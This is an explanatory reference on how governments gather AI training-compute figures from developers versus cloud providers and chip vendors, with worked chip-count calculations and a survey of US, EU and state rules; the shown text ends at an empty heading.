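# Gaps in AI training-compute reporting that relies on third-party records

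## What compute reporting is and who holds the records

Compute reporting means telling a government how much computing power a company has used, or plans to use, to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many rules require the developer, the company that trains the model, to supply the figure itself. Others rely on records from the cloud provider that rented out the chips or the vendor that sold them. A third-party record is one kept by someone other than the developer, and regulators value it because the developer did not write it.

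### Training compute as a measure

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers run examples through the network and adjust the weights after each batch to improve the output. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Technical texts call an operation a FLOP (floating-point operation), which readers easily confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. A reporting threshold of 10^26 refers to total operations, not operations per second.

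Governments want to know which models deserve attention before release, and training compute is one of the few properties of a model that anyone can estimate that early. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives several reasons for using it. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws". Developers can estimate the figure while they are still planning, and outsiders can check it without seeing any code. Compute is also expensive, so rules that apply above a compute threshold mainly affect the best-funded developers.

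There is also a practical reason, because hardware is harder to hide than the other technical ingredients of an AI model, data and algorithms, which people can copy and share with little effort. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power, and that a small number of companies dominate production of those chips.

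Training compute is a flawed measure of capability because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and some specialised models are very capable despite using little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but kept it as the most appropriate approach for now, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

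### How many chips make 10^26 operations

The basic formula has four terms:

**training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds**

A chip's peak performance is the manufacturer's rating. Utilisation is the share of that peak the workload achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues say that utilisation is usually 20% to 60% for language models, and that a large training run usually lasts two to four months.

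A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, so this example uses that number. The chip in the example is the NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that much of the literature uses as a standard unit. Its fastest version peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training. The example assumes 34% utilisation and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

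- One chip performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10^21 operations.
- The run therefore needs 10^26 ÷ (2.61 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000 chips.

A single H100 working at the same rate would need more than 9,000 years.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what compute providers could do for regulators, gives about 60,000 H100s for the same duration and utilisation. Its footnote does not state a peak speed, but 60,000 chips implies about 630 trillion operations per second per chip. The slower version of the H100, which plugs into a standard PCIe slot, peaks at about 757 trillion and would bring the count to roughly 50,000, so the choice of version could account for only part of the gap.

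The opposite error is just as easy to make. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit work, with an asterisk because the figure applies to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips weights that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern. The ordinary "dense" figure is half as large. Anyone who puts the larger number into the formula will conclude that 19,000 chips suffice. A rule that converts operations into a number of chips should therefore state which peak rate and number format it assumes.

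Utilisation matters even more. With the dense peak and a 90-day run, the number of chips needed ranges from about 22,000 at 60% utilisation to about 65,000 at 20%. These are large clusters on any assumption, though several companies have had hardware on this scale for some time. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s and, according to Erben and colleagues, xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 in July 2024. At 34% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

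### What each record holder knows

The developer, the compute provider and the chip vendor may each have records relevant to the formula. A compute provider is a firm that rents computing hardware to customers for AI work or provides it to its own AI teams. The table shows what each party normally knows first-hand.

| | Developer | Compute provider | Chip vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Yes, across all its suppliers | Yes, in its own data centres | How many it sold, and to which buyer |
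| Peak speed | Yes, including the number format it used | The chip model, but often not the number format | The chip model |
| Time in use | Yes | Yes, from billing | No |
| Utilisation | Yes, if it logs it | Sometimes, from monitoring | No |
| Which model the operations went into | Yes | No, only by inference | No |

The developer has by far the most complete information. Only the developer can say whether a given month of computing trained a particular model, ran ten small experiments, or provided a service to users. It is also the only party sure to know about every supplier it used.

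Egan and Heim (2023) note in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that compute providers bill in chip-hours, which can be converted into operations. The 90-day run above comes to about 83 million chip-hours. A provider also has the customer's name and payment details, and it usually tracks power consumption and network traffic to keep its machines working. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter the billing data but could falsify much of the identity data. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or training data, and they design their services so that they cannot.

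The vendor knows less than either, since its direct knowledge ends at the sale. A sales ledger can show that a company bought 40,000 chips, and so what it could train, but not whether the chips ran for 90 days or sat in a warehouse. Sastry and colleagues accordingly list a registry of AI chips as a separate mechanism from usage reports by cloud providers and developers.

### The case for an intermediary

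Developers have a reason to understate their training compute, so relying on their reports alone is risky, even if they know the most and asking them would be the simplest rule. In the EU, for example, a developer whose model falls in the "systemic risk" category must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer that reports compute below the threshold can hope to avoid that work. A regulator can check the developer's figure against an intermediary's record.

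Two further arguments for relying on providers are that it would limit costs for regulators and for the providers themselves. Few companies can supply computing on this scale, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator would have few firms to supervise. The providers also already collect most of the relevant data for billing. Heim and colleagues call record keeping "highly feasible" for this reason, drawing on providers' privacy policies and interviews with large and small providers.

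Governments already use private firms in this way. Banks must identify their customers and keep records of transactions, and airlines must verify who their passengers are and refuse boarding in specified cases. Most proposals follow the banking model. Egan and Heim want compute providers to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is and who owns or controls it, once the customer's use of compute passes a threshold.

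The analogy between compute providers and banks is good but imperfect. Providers have the advantage of being far fewer than banks. But a bank sees the sum of money that a reporting rule counts, whereas a provider sees chip-hours and has to infer the number of operations and their purpose. Bank customers also break large transfers into small ones to stay under reporting limits, and a developer could split a training run across several providers for the same reason.

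Heim and colleagues give compute providers four possible roles:

- **Securer.** The provider protects the model and its training data from theft, with guards and locks as well as network defences.
- **Record keeper.** It retains high-level information on who used how much computing, so that authorities can, for instance, trace a model to its maker after an accident.
- **Verifier.** It actively checks what customers tell it, such as their identity or the claim that a large job consisted of several small models.
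- **Enforcer.** It limits or cuts off access, for example until a developer proves that it has notified the government of a large run.

Compute reporting depends mostly on keeping records and verifying them, and verification takes considerably more effort. A provider already has most of the data it would need to store, but to verify a claim it must investigate and risk wrongly accusing a customer. Reporting to the government is a further step. Heim and colleagues suggest that in many cases providers should hold the information and release it only when legally required, with proactive reports for cases such as large training runs.

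### Renting, owning, and renting from an investor

All of this assumes that an intermediary exists, and that depends on how the developer gets its chips.

When a developer rents compute from an unaffiliated provider, the developer's logs and the provider's invoices both record the usage. If the developer reports only half of what it used, its report will not match the invoices.

A developer that owns its chips holds the only records of their use. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own AI products. Such a firm is both a compute provider and a developer, so the company that has to file the report also keeps the usage logs. Egan and Heim left open whether a KYC scheme should cover in-house computing, which would require a definition of "compute provider" that includes more than cloud businesses. Heim and colleagues take a firmer position, arguing that a technology company should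 not escape a rule by labelling its usage "internal provisions". A wider definition would usefully require the firm to keep logs and produce them, but those logs would still not be independent evidence.

Some developers fall between these cases because they rent from a company with a financial stake in them. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon, and see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such pairs, because both companies gain when the developer advances quickly. They infer this from the incentives, not from a known case of falsified records. Erben and colleagues make the point more mildly, saying that provider data may be less valuable as a check where provider and developer are closely integrated. It seems reasonable to treat an investor's records as weaker evidence than an unaffiliated provider's but still much better than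 none, since faking an invoice between two companies requires falsifying both companies' books.

A regulator can count on third-party records of training compute only where a third party took part in the transaction and had a duty to keep them. A cloud provider without that duty will still have billing data, but it decides for itself how long to store the data and how carefully to check who the customer is. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify their customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. A duty on cloud providers also would not cover a developer that uses its own chips. Suppose a developer runs 38,000 H100s for 90 days. If it rented them from an unconnected provider, there is an invoice for about 82 million chip-hours. If the chips are in its own building, the only outside record may be a bill of sale, and the regulator has to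 rely on the developer's account of everything after delivery.

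## Identify whose records each reporting rule uses

Very few laws require anyone to give a regulator the cloud provider's invoice. Since 2023, officials in Washington have proposed two sets of reports based on cloud or cluster records, and California's legislature passed a third, but none of the three is in force. The laws in force in late 2026 rely on the developer instead.

A compute threshold can determine which companies a rule covers, or it can set the point at which a company must report how much compute it used. Most laws that people call "compute-based" use the threshold only to determine coverage. A developer above 10^26 operations must publish safety documents and report accidents, but it doesn't have to tell the government its total compute.

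### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It created two reporting duties, one for developers and one for owners of large clusters, and required the Commerce Department to propose a third for cloud providers.

The developer duty applied to companies training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order applied this duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training activities and plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

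The cluster duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and had a combined theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. The duty covered cloud companies as well as developers with their own hardware. But it did not require them to report how a cluster was used, and a cloud company did not have to name the customers who rented the machines.

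Reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit speed, or about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on that chip. Both counts are well above the 38,000 H100s that can complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days. The owner of a 38,000-chip cluster would have had nothing to report as an owner, so the government would have depended entirely on the developer to learn of the run.

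The developer duty did produce some reports. On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the duties.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

Commerce published its proposal for cloud providers three days after the survey went out. It used third-party records more than any other federal proposal. It applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), which rent out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

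Under the proposal, providers would have to run KYC checks on foreign customers before opening an account, collecting names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses used to log in. They would also have to identify each customer's beneficial owners, the individuals who control the customer or hold at least 25% of it, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Separately, providers would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks.

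The text of the second part, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a page in a database of AI laws and policies, sets out how a report would have worked:

- The duty began when the provider had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The proposal borrowed this term from the export-control rules, where it includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by declining to look.
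- The provider then had 15 days to file. A foreign company reselling the provider's service had 15 days to report to the provider, which had to pass the report on to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction.
- The report had to identify the customer and give an estimate of the number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and the model of chip.

So the provider would have had to estimate the training compute of its customer's run. No other rule or bill covered here would have required that estimate from anyone but the developer. However, the proposal did not contain a threshold and left the technical conditions for a covered model to later interpretive rules.

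In one of the proposal's worked examples, a US company buys a stake in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train a covered model. That counts as a covered transaction, so the investor must report it. The drafters had evidently considered partnerships in which provider and developer both gain from fast progress, but they addressed them only where the developer was foreign.

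The proposed rule exempted an account entirely if the provider established that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. The legal basis probably explains this exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the official notice of the proposal, cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for threats that originate abroad, and a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rent American servers. Neither gives an obvious basis for collecting records on a US company that trains a model on US machines.

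BIS had asked for comments on the identity checks in 2021, before the plan included training reports. Respondents generally supported checking every prospective customer, though some doubted that checks would work, because capable attackers know how to get around them. Respondents also told BIS that providers normally required an email address and a payment method to open an account, but that other requirements varied.

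Commerce never completed the rule, as far as the public record shows. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, two months after Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports, but the 2021 order remained, so Commerce could in principle have gone ahead with the identity checks alone.

### The September 2024 proposal for quarterly reports

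The January 2024 survey was a one-time exercise, and BIS wanted a permanent system. It published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. A company would have to notify BIS each quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

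The duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It planned a separate survey for biological models above 10^23 operations.

The draft kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but changed the description of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. It also dropped the order's requirement that the machines sit in a single data centre, so several buildings with fast enough links between them could arguably have counted as one cluster. The draft specified peak performance "without sparsity", which rules out the doubled figures in chip datasheets. It did not specify a number format, so the threshold could have meant either 101,000 H100s or half as many.

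The higher network speed would have made little difference to the largest sites, because clusters of H100s commonly use 400 Gbit/s links. Clusters of the previous-generation A100 often use 200 Gbit/s links and would not have been covered, but it would take about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second. The single-site wording probably mattered more, since it would have let an owner stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between neighbouring buildings.

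The draft did not expressly require developers to report their total training compute. Developers had to identify the activity in their notification, so BIS would have known that a run exceeded 10^26 operations but not by how much. BIS's follow-up questions were to cover training activities, security, ownership of the weights, red-team results and other safety matters. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have added a question about compute, and it would have been odd not to.

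This proposal used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports and records from "any person" to assess the industrial base. It could therefore cover domestic companies, which the January proposal could not. BIS might well have been able to use the same power to require cloud providers to report their American customers' large runs, but it did not propose this. Commerce had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked four months later, and it appears not to have issued one since.

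### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Most of the debate was about the safety duties it placed on the developers of those models, but it also had a section on companies that operate computing clusters.

An operator needed written procedures for any customer that used enough compute to train a covered model. It had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and recheck this information if the customer returned for another job of that size. It also had to log the internet addresses the customer connected from, be able to shut down the customer's workload promptly, and keep records for seven years, which the state's attorney general could request. The definition of a cluster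 used the same thresholds as the executive order, 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gbit/s.

These duties would have applied whatever the customer's nationality. A Californian developer renting from an American cloud company would have been responsible for its own model, while the cloud company kept separate records on the developer. The cloud company would not have had to report a compute figure, or send anything unless the attorney general asked, but an investigator would have known that the records existed and who held them.

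Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting to its use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. The cluster provisions were not his stated reason for the veto, but California's next attempt left them out.

### The EU's notification duty

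The EU AI Act is the main law in force that requires a developer to give an authority information about its training compute. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its systemic-risk category. The model's provider, meaning the company that places it on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means a compute estimate. Providers must also record training compute in the technical documentation that the Commission can request.

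The threshold is a tenth of the American one. With the assumptions used earlier, about 3,800 H100s could reach it in 90 days.

The duty depends on where the company offers the model, so an American developer that trains in Texas and sells in the EU has to notify. A provider has to notify even if it releases the model as open source or believes the model is harmless. It can argue alongside the notification that the model should not count as a systemic risk. The act does not cover models outside the EU market or those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

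These obligations have applied since August 2, 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. It can also designate an unreported model on its own initiative. But the act does not require compute providers to report large training runs, so the Commission has to learn of such models some other way, perhaps from public information or an alert by the act's panel of scientific experts.

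### The state laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All developers of such models must publish a transparency report with each model release and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the state.

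None of these documents has to state the model's training compute. The transparency report covers details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The 10^26 threshold only determines who has to write the report, and each developer calculates for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. A developer that wrongly puts its compute below the threshold, by mistake or on purpose, will not publish a report, and the state will be unable to distinguish this from compliance.

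Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Legislators formally passed the amendments in 2026. The act uses the same 10^26 definition as California's law and the same $500 million revenue test for its heavier duties, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York also requires large developers to register, a requirement that began in November 2026. Developers must tell the state who they are, who owns them and whom to contact. This gives officials a list of companies to supervise, but the list does not include how much compute any of them used.

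Illinois followed with SB 315. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent third-party audits as SB 315's main distinguishing feature. It describes transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as duties common to the three states, but does not include compute reporting among them. The column still calls SB 315 a bill, while the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a July guide to the federal FRONTIER Act, lists it among existing state statutes.

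In all three states, the public or the authorities learn more about how large developers manage risk, but no state law provides for an outside record. That may be reasonable if a threshold's only purpose is to identify the biggest companies, since most of them are well known and train openly at this scale. It works less well for developers that are close to the threshold or have not announced what they are doing, and an outside record would be most useful for them.

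### Bills before Congress

A House bill from Rep. Josh Gottheimer, in text dated January 11, 2026, would revive know-your-customer checks for cloud companies. It would direct the Commerce Department to make US infrastructure-as-a-service providers verify the identity of their foreign customers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using the service, the provider would have to share the verification with the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The term comes from the tax code and includes companies based in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

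The bill's duties apply to any use of the cloud service, although its title refers to training AI models. The bill has no compute threshold and does not require an estimate of the operations a customer used. A regulator would learn that a company had an account, but not whether it rented ten chips or 40,000. The bill is a much weaker compute-reporting rule than the January 2024 proposal, although it would be easier for providers to follow.

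The January text, which would mandate KYC rules, and the Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and Rep. John Moolenaar introduced in late June, are best treated as separate proposals, although sources describe the June bill inconsistently. Most of the press release, the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), describes a bill that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. The official title of H.R. 9546, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), supports that description, since it refers to exceptions for notifications to the government about specified foreign entities. But Moolenaar, quoted in the same release, speaks of requiring cloud companies to verify their users, and the Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* reported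 an untitled, unnumbered bill requiring KYC rules, which matches the January text. H.R. 9546 went to the House Judiciary Committee.

According to Gottheimer's office, cloud providers need a new exception because current law generally prohibits them from disclosing customers' content or records to the government. A provider that noticed an undeclared 10^26 run might therefore risk breaking the law by reporting it voluntarily. H.R. 9546 would remove that risk only for customers associated with US adversaries. To report an American developer's run, the provider would still need a legal demand or some other exception.

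Two measures on remote access to restricted chips also focus on foreign users. One is the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026 but still needed the Senate's approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The other is an interim Commerce rule of November 16.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, takes the state approach to the national level. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had included an earlier version in a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. They then divided the draft into separate bills. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the developer's size:

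- **All frontier developers** must publish a transparency report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- **Large frontier developers** must also publish a risk framework, hire an independent auditor each year and register with the Commerce Department. A developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
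- **Very large frontier developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must in addition submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

The spending test improves on the state laws because it can catch a well-funded developer that has few sales. Otherwise the bill has the same gap. The registration statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the transparency report covers roughly what California's does. Neither includes training compute. The bill prohibits knowingly false statements in a transparency report only on subjects the report must cover, so the prohibition would not apply to a false compute figure that a developer volunteered. An auditor could look at compute logs if needed, but its task is to assess whether the developer complies with its risk framework.

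The bill would require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review the threshold at least every two years, and would let that official raise it but not lower it.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk from frontier models. Trahan's office says the provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had found that the June draft's wording could also displace all three. This would change compute reporting little, since neither the state laws nor the Act requires developers to report a compute figure.

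LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction on July 23 and its referral to committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December. But Democrats won the House in the November elections, and by December 1 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

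### Few rules collect both records

A regulator can compare a developer's report with a third-party record only if both cover the same training run. American rules have tended to require the two for different groups of companies. Cloud providers' duties have mostly concerned foreign customers, while domestic developers have mostly reported on themselves.

The two rules Commerce proposed in 2024 would rarely have produced reports from both the developer and the cloud company on the same training run. If both rules had become final, an American developer that rented 38,000 H100s from an American cloud company for 90 days would have reported its run to BIS, and the cloud company would have reported nothing about it. If a foreign developer had rented the same chips and trained from abroad, the cloud company would have reported the run and the developer would not. An exception would have been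 an American subsidiary training a model for its foreign parent. The cluster reports would not have helped much, because they described the hardware and not its users, and this cluster was too small to need one.

The same run in late 2026 produces even less reporting. A large American developer has to publish its safety documents in California and register in New York. To sell the model in the EU, it must also notify the Commission and support the notification with a compute estimate. The cloud company has no duty to report the run under these laws. It still has its invoice for 82 million chip-hours, but a regulator would need a reason and legal authority to request it.

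SB 1047 was the exception, since it gave duties to both the developer and the cluster operator, regardless of nationality. It is also a helpful precedent for new rules, because the operator only had to keep a file and produce it on request, a much lighter burden than the 15-day reports in the January 2024 proposal. Its main weakness as a check was that neither the developer nor the operator had to state a compute total, so the attorney general would have had no totals to compare between their accounts of the run.

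The table lists each rule and bill. "Compute figure" means that somebody has to report an amount of compute or computing capacity, not just that a threshold was crossed.

| Rule or bill | Who reports or keeps records | Trigger | Whose record | Main exemptions | Compute figure? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, developers | Developers of dual-use foundation models | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Developer's | Models below the threshold | Not expressly | Revoked January 2025 |
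| Executive Order 14110, clusters | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large cluster | 10^20 operations per second, 100 Gbit/s, one site | Cluster owner's | Smaller clusters; customers' use of any cluster | Yes, capacity only | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | Foreign person's training of a large model; threshold left to later rules | Compute provider's | Accounts owned entirely by US persons | Yes, estimated operations | Apparently never made final |
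| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | US persons, each quarter | Run above 10^26, or cluster above 10^20 per second and 300 Gbit/s | Developer's or cluster owner's | Foreign developers outside the US | Not expressly | Apparently never made final |
| California SB 1047, cluster section | Cluster operators | Customer using enough compute to train a covered model | Compute provider's | Smaller customers | No | Vetoed September 2024 |
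| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | 10^25 operations | Developer's | Models outside the EU market; military and national security uses | Yes | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10^26; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developer's | Models below the threshold | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 10^26 and $500 million revenue | Developer's | Smaller developers, for the main duties | No | Registration since November 2026; in effect January 2027 |
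| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Scope similar to California and New York | Developer's, with outside audits | Similar to California and New York | Not among its main duties | State law |
| House cloud KYC text, January 2026 | US cloud providers | Foreign customer; no compute threshold | Compute provider's | US customers | No | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Frontier developers, in tiers | 10^26; more duties by revenue and AI spending | Developer's, with outside audits | Models below the threshold | No | In committee; under revision in December 2026 |

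## Estimate training compute from a cloud provider's records

Commerce's January 2024 proposal would have made cloud providers estimate the number of operations in a foreign customer's training run. A provider can already make a rough estimate from its billing records, without looking at the customer's code or data. But a bill covers everything the customer did with the chips, so the provider also has to work out how much of the computing was training and whether it all went into one model. There is much less evidence that providers can do this reliably.

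### Five kinds of record

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's information into five groups. In the table, a node is a single computer in a data centre, often with several AI chips, and a cluster is a group of nodes that can work together on one job. They interviewed providers from October 2023 to February 2024, so some details may have changed.

| Record | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | How far to trust it |
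|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Chip model, number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard for a customer to alter |
| Cluster-level | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Good evidence of activity, indirect evidence of its purpose |
| Node-level | Activity of each chip's processing cores and memory | Some providers do | More detailed, but still indirect about purpose |
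| Workload-level | Code, training data, training settings | No, by design | Would settle most questions, but providers cannot normally see it |

Billing records are the best place to start, because the provider and the customer both have a financial reason to check them. Few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run, so a provider can afford to investigate who each one is. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners.

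Reading the counters inside a chip requires privileged software on the node. A provider without that access can still measure power and network traffic from outside the node. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring at network switches as well as on the chips.

### From chip-hours to operations

Compute accounting means estimating how much compute a customer used. In its theoretical form it needs only the billing data and the formula from the start of this reference, with an assumed value for utilisation. Take a customer that rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days:

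- The bill comes to 40,000 × 2,160 hours = 86.4 million chip-hours, or 3.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- At the dense 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could perform 3.08 × 10^26 operations.
- At 34% utilisation, they would perform 1.05 × 10^26.

That is just above a 10^26 threshold, but the result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Across the usual range of 20% to 60%, the same bill gives between 6.2 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 operations, crossing the threshold at 32.5%. A rule that lets each provider pick its own utilisation figure would therefore treat identical rentals differently. The bill also does not show whether the customer used 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the peak rate.

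Heim and colleagues say that theoretical accounting is mainly useful for setting an upper limit on a customer's compute. An estimate that assumes 34% utilisation is a best guess rather than an upper limit, because the customer may have run its chips more efficiently. An upper limit has to assume 100% utilisation in the fastest number format the customer could plausibly have used. An H100 doing dense 8-bit arithmetic peaks at about 1,980 trillion operations per second, so a run of 10^26 operations needs at least 14 million H100-hours.

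A customer billed for fewer than 14 million H100-hours cannot have completed such a run with that provider, though it may have done part of one there. This first test rules out nearly all customers, since very few rent on this scale, and it requires no new data.

The empirical form replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. Providers have several to choose from:

- **Performance counters** inside the chip record things like the number of instructions it has executed. They are the most direct source, but reading them may require the vendor's own tool.
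- **Memory traffic**, the rate at which a chip reads and writes data, also helps in estimating the number of operations.
- **Power consumption** rises sharply when a chip goes from idle to busy. It does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider has to calibrate the relationship for each type of device.
- **Network traffic** between nodes says less about the number of operations but shows which nodes were working together.

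The "GPU utilisation" percentage in NVIDIA's standard monitoring software is easy to misuse. It is the share of time in which the chip was running any task, so it can be close to 100% while the chip performs a third of the operations it is capable of. A provider that put this percentage into the formula would greatly overstate the total.

Accurate measurements of chip utilization can change whether the estimate exceeds 10^26 operations. If the counters showed that the 40,000 chips averaged 30% of their peak, the customer's total would be 9.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26.

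### One bill, several possible runs

Even a perfect count of operations is only an upper bound on the size of any one training run, because it includes every program the customer ran. Heim and colleagues note that the same set of nodes could be used for a single training run, several smaller ones, or deploying a model. The table shows these three cases for the 40,000 rented chips, again at 34% utilisation, and adds a mixed case.

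| What the customer did for 90 days | Chip-hours on the bill | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| One run on all 40,000 chips | 86.4 million | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Four runs side by side, on 10,000 chips each | 86.4 million | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| One run for 60 days, then answering users' requests | 86.4 million | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Answering users' requests throughout | 86.4 million | None |

Only the first customer has trained a model above 10^26 operations. The second has trained four models, each above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The last has trained nothing and used the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers.

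Network records can rule out some of these explanations. If the nodes formed four groups that exchanged no data with one another, a single run on all 40,000 chips is very unlikely. Internet traffic also helps, because a service with millions of users constantly receives requests and sends answers, while a training run needs little outside contact. But a company can also use inference to generate training data for its next model, which might also produce little outside traffic.

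The hardest case for a provider is probably a customer that trains several models one after another. Four runs of 22.5 days each on all 40,000 chips would produce the same bill as one 90-day run, and all the nodes would communicate throughout. To the provider, this would look much like one long run with three interruptions, although each model would have used only a quarter of the compute.

### Recognising a training run

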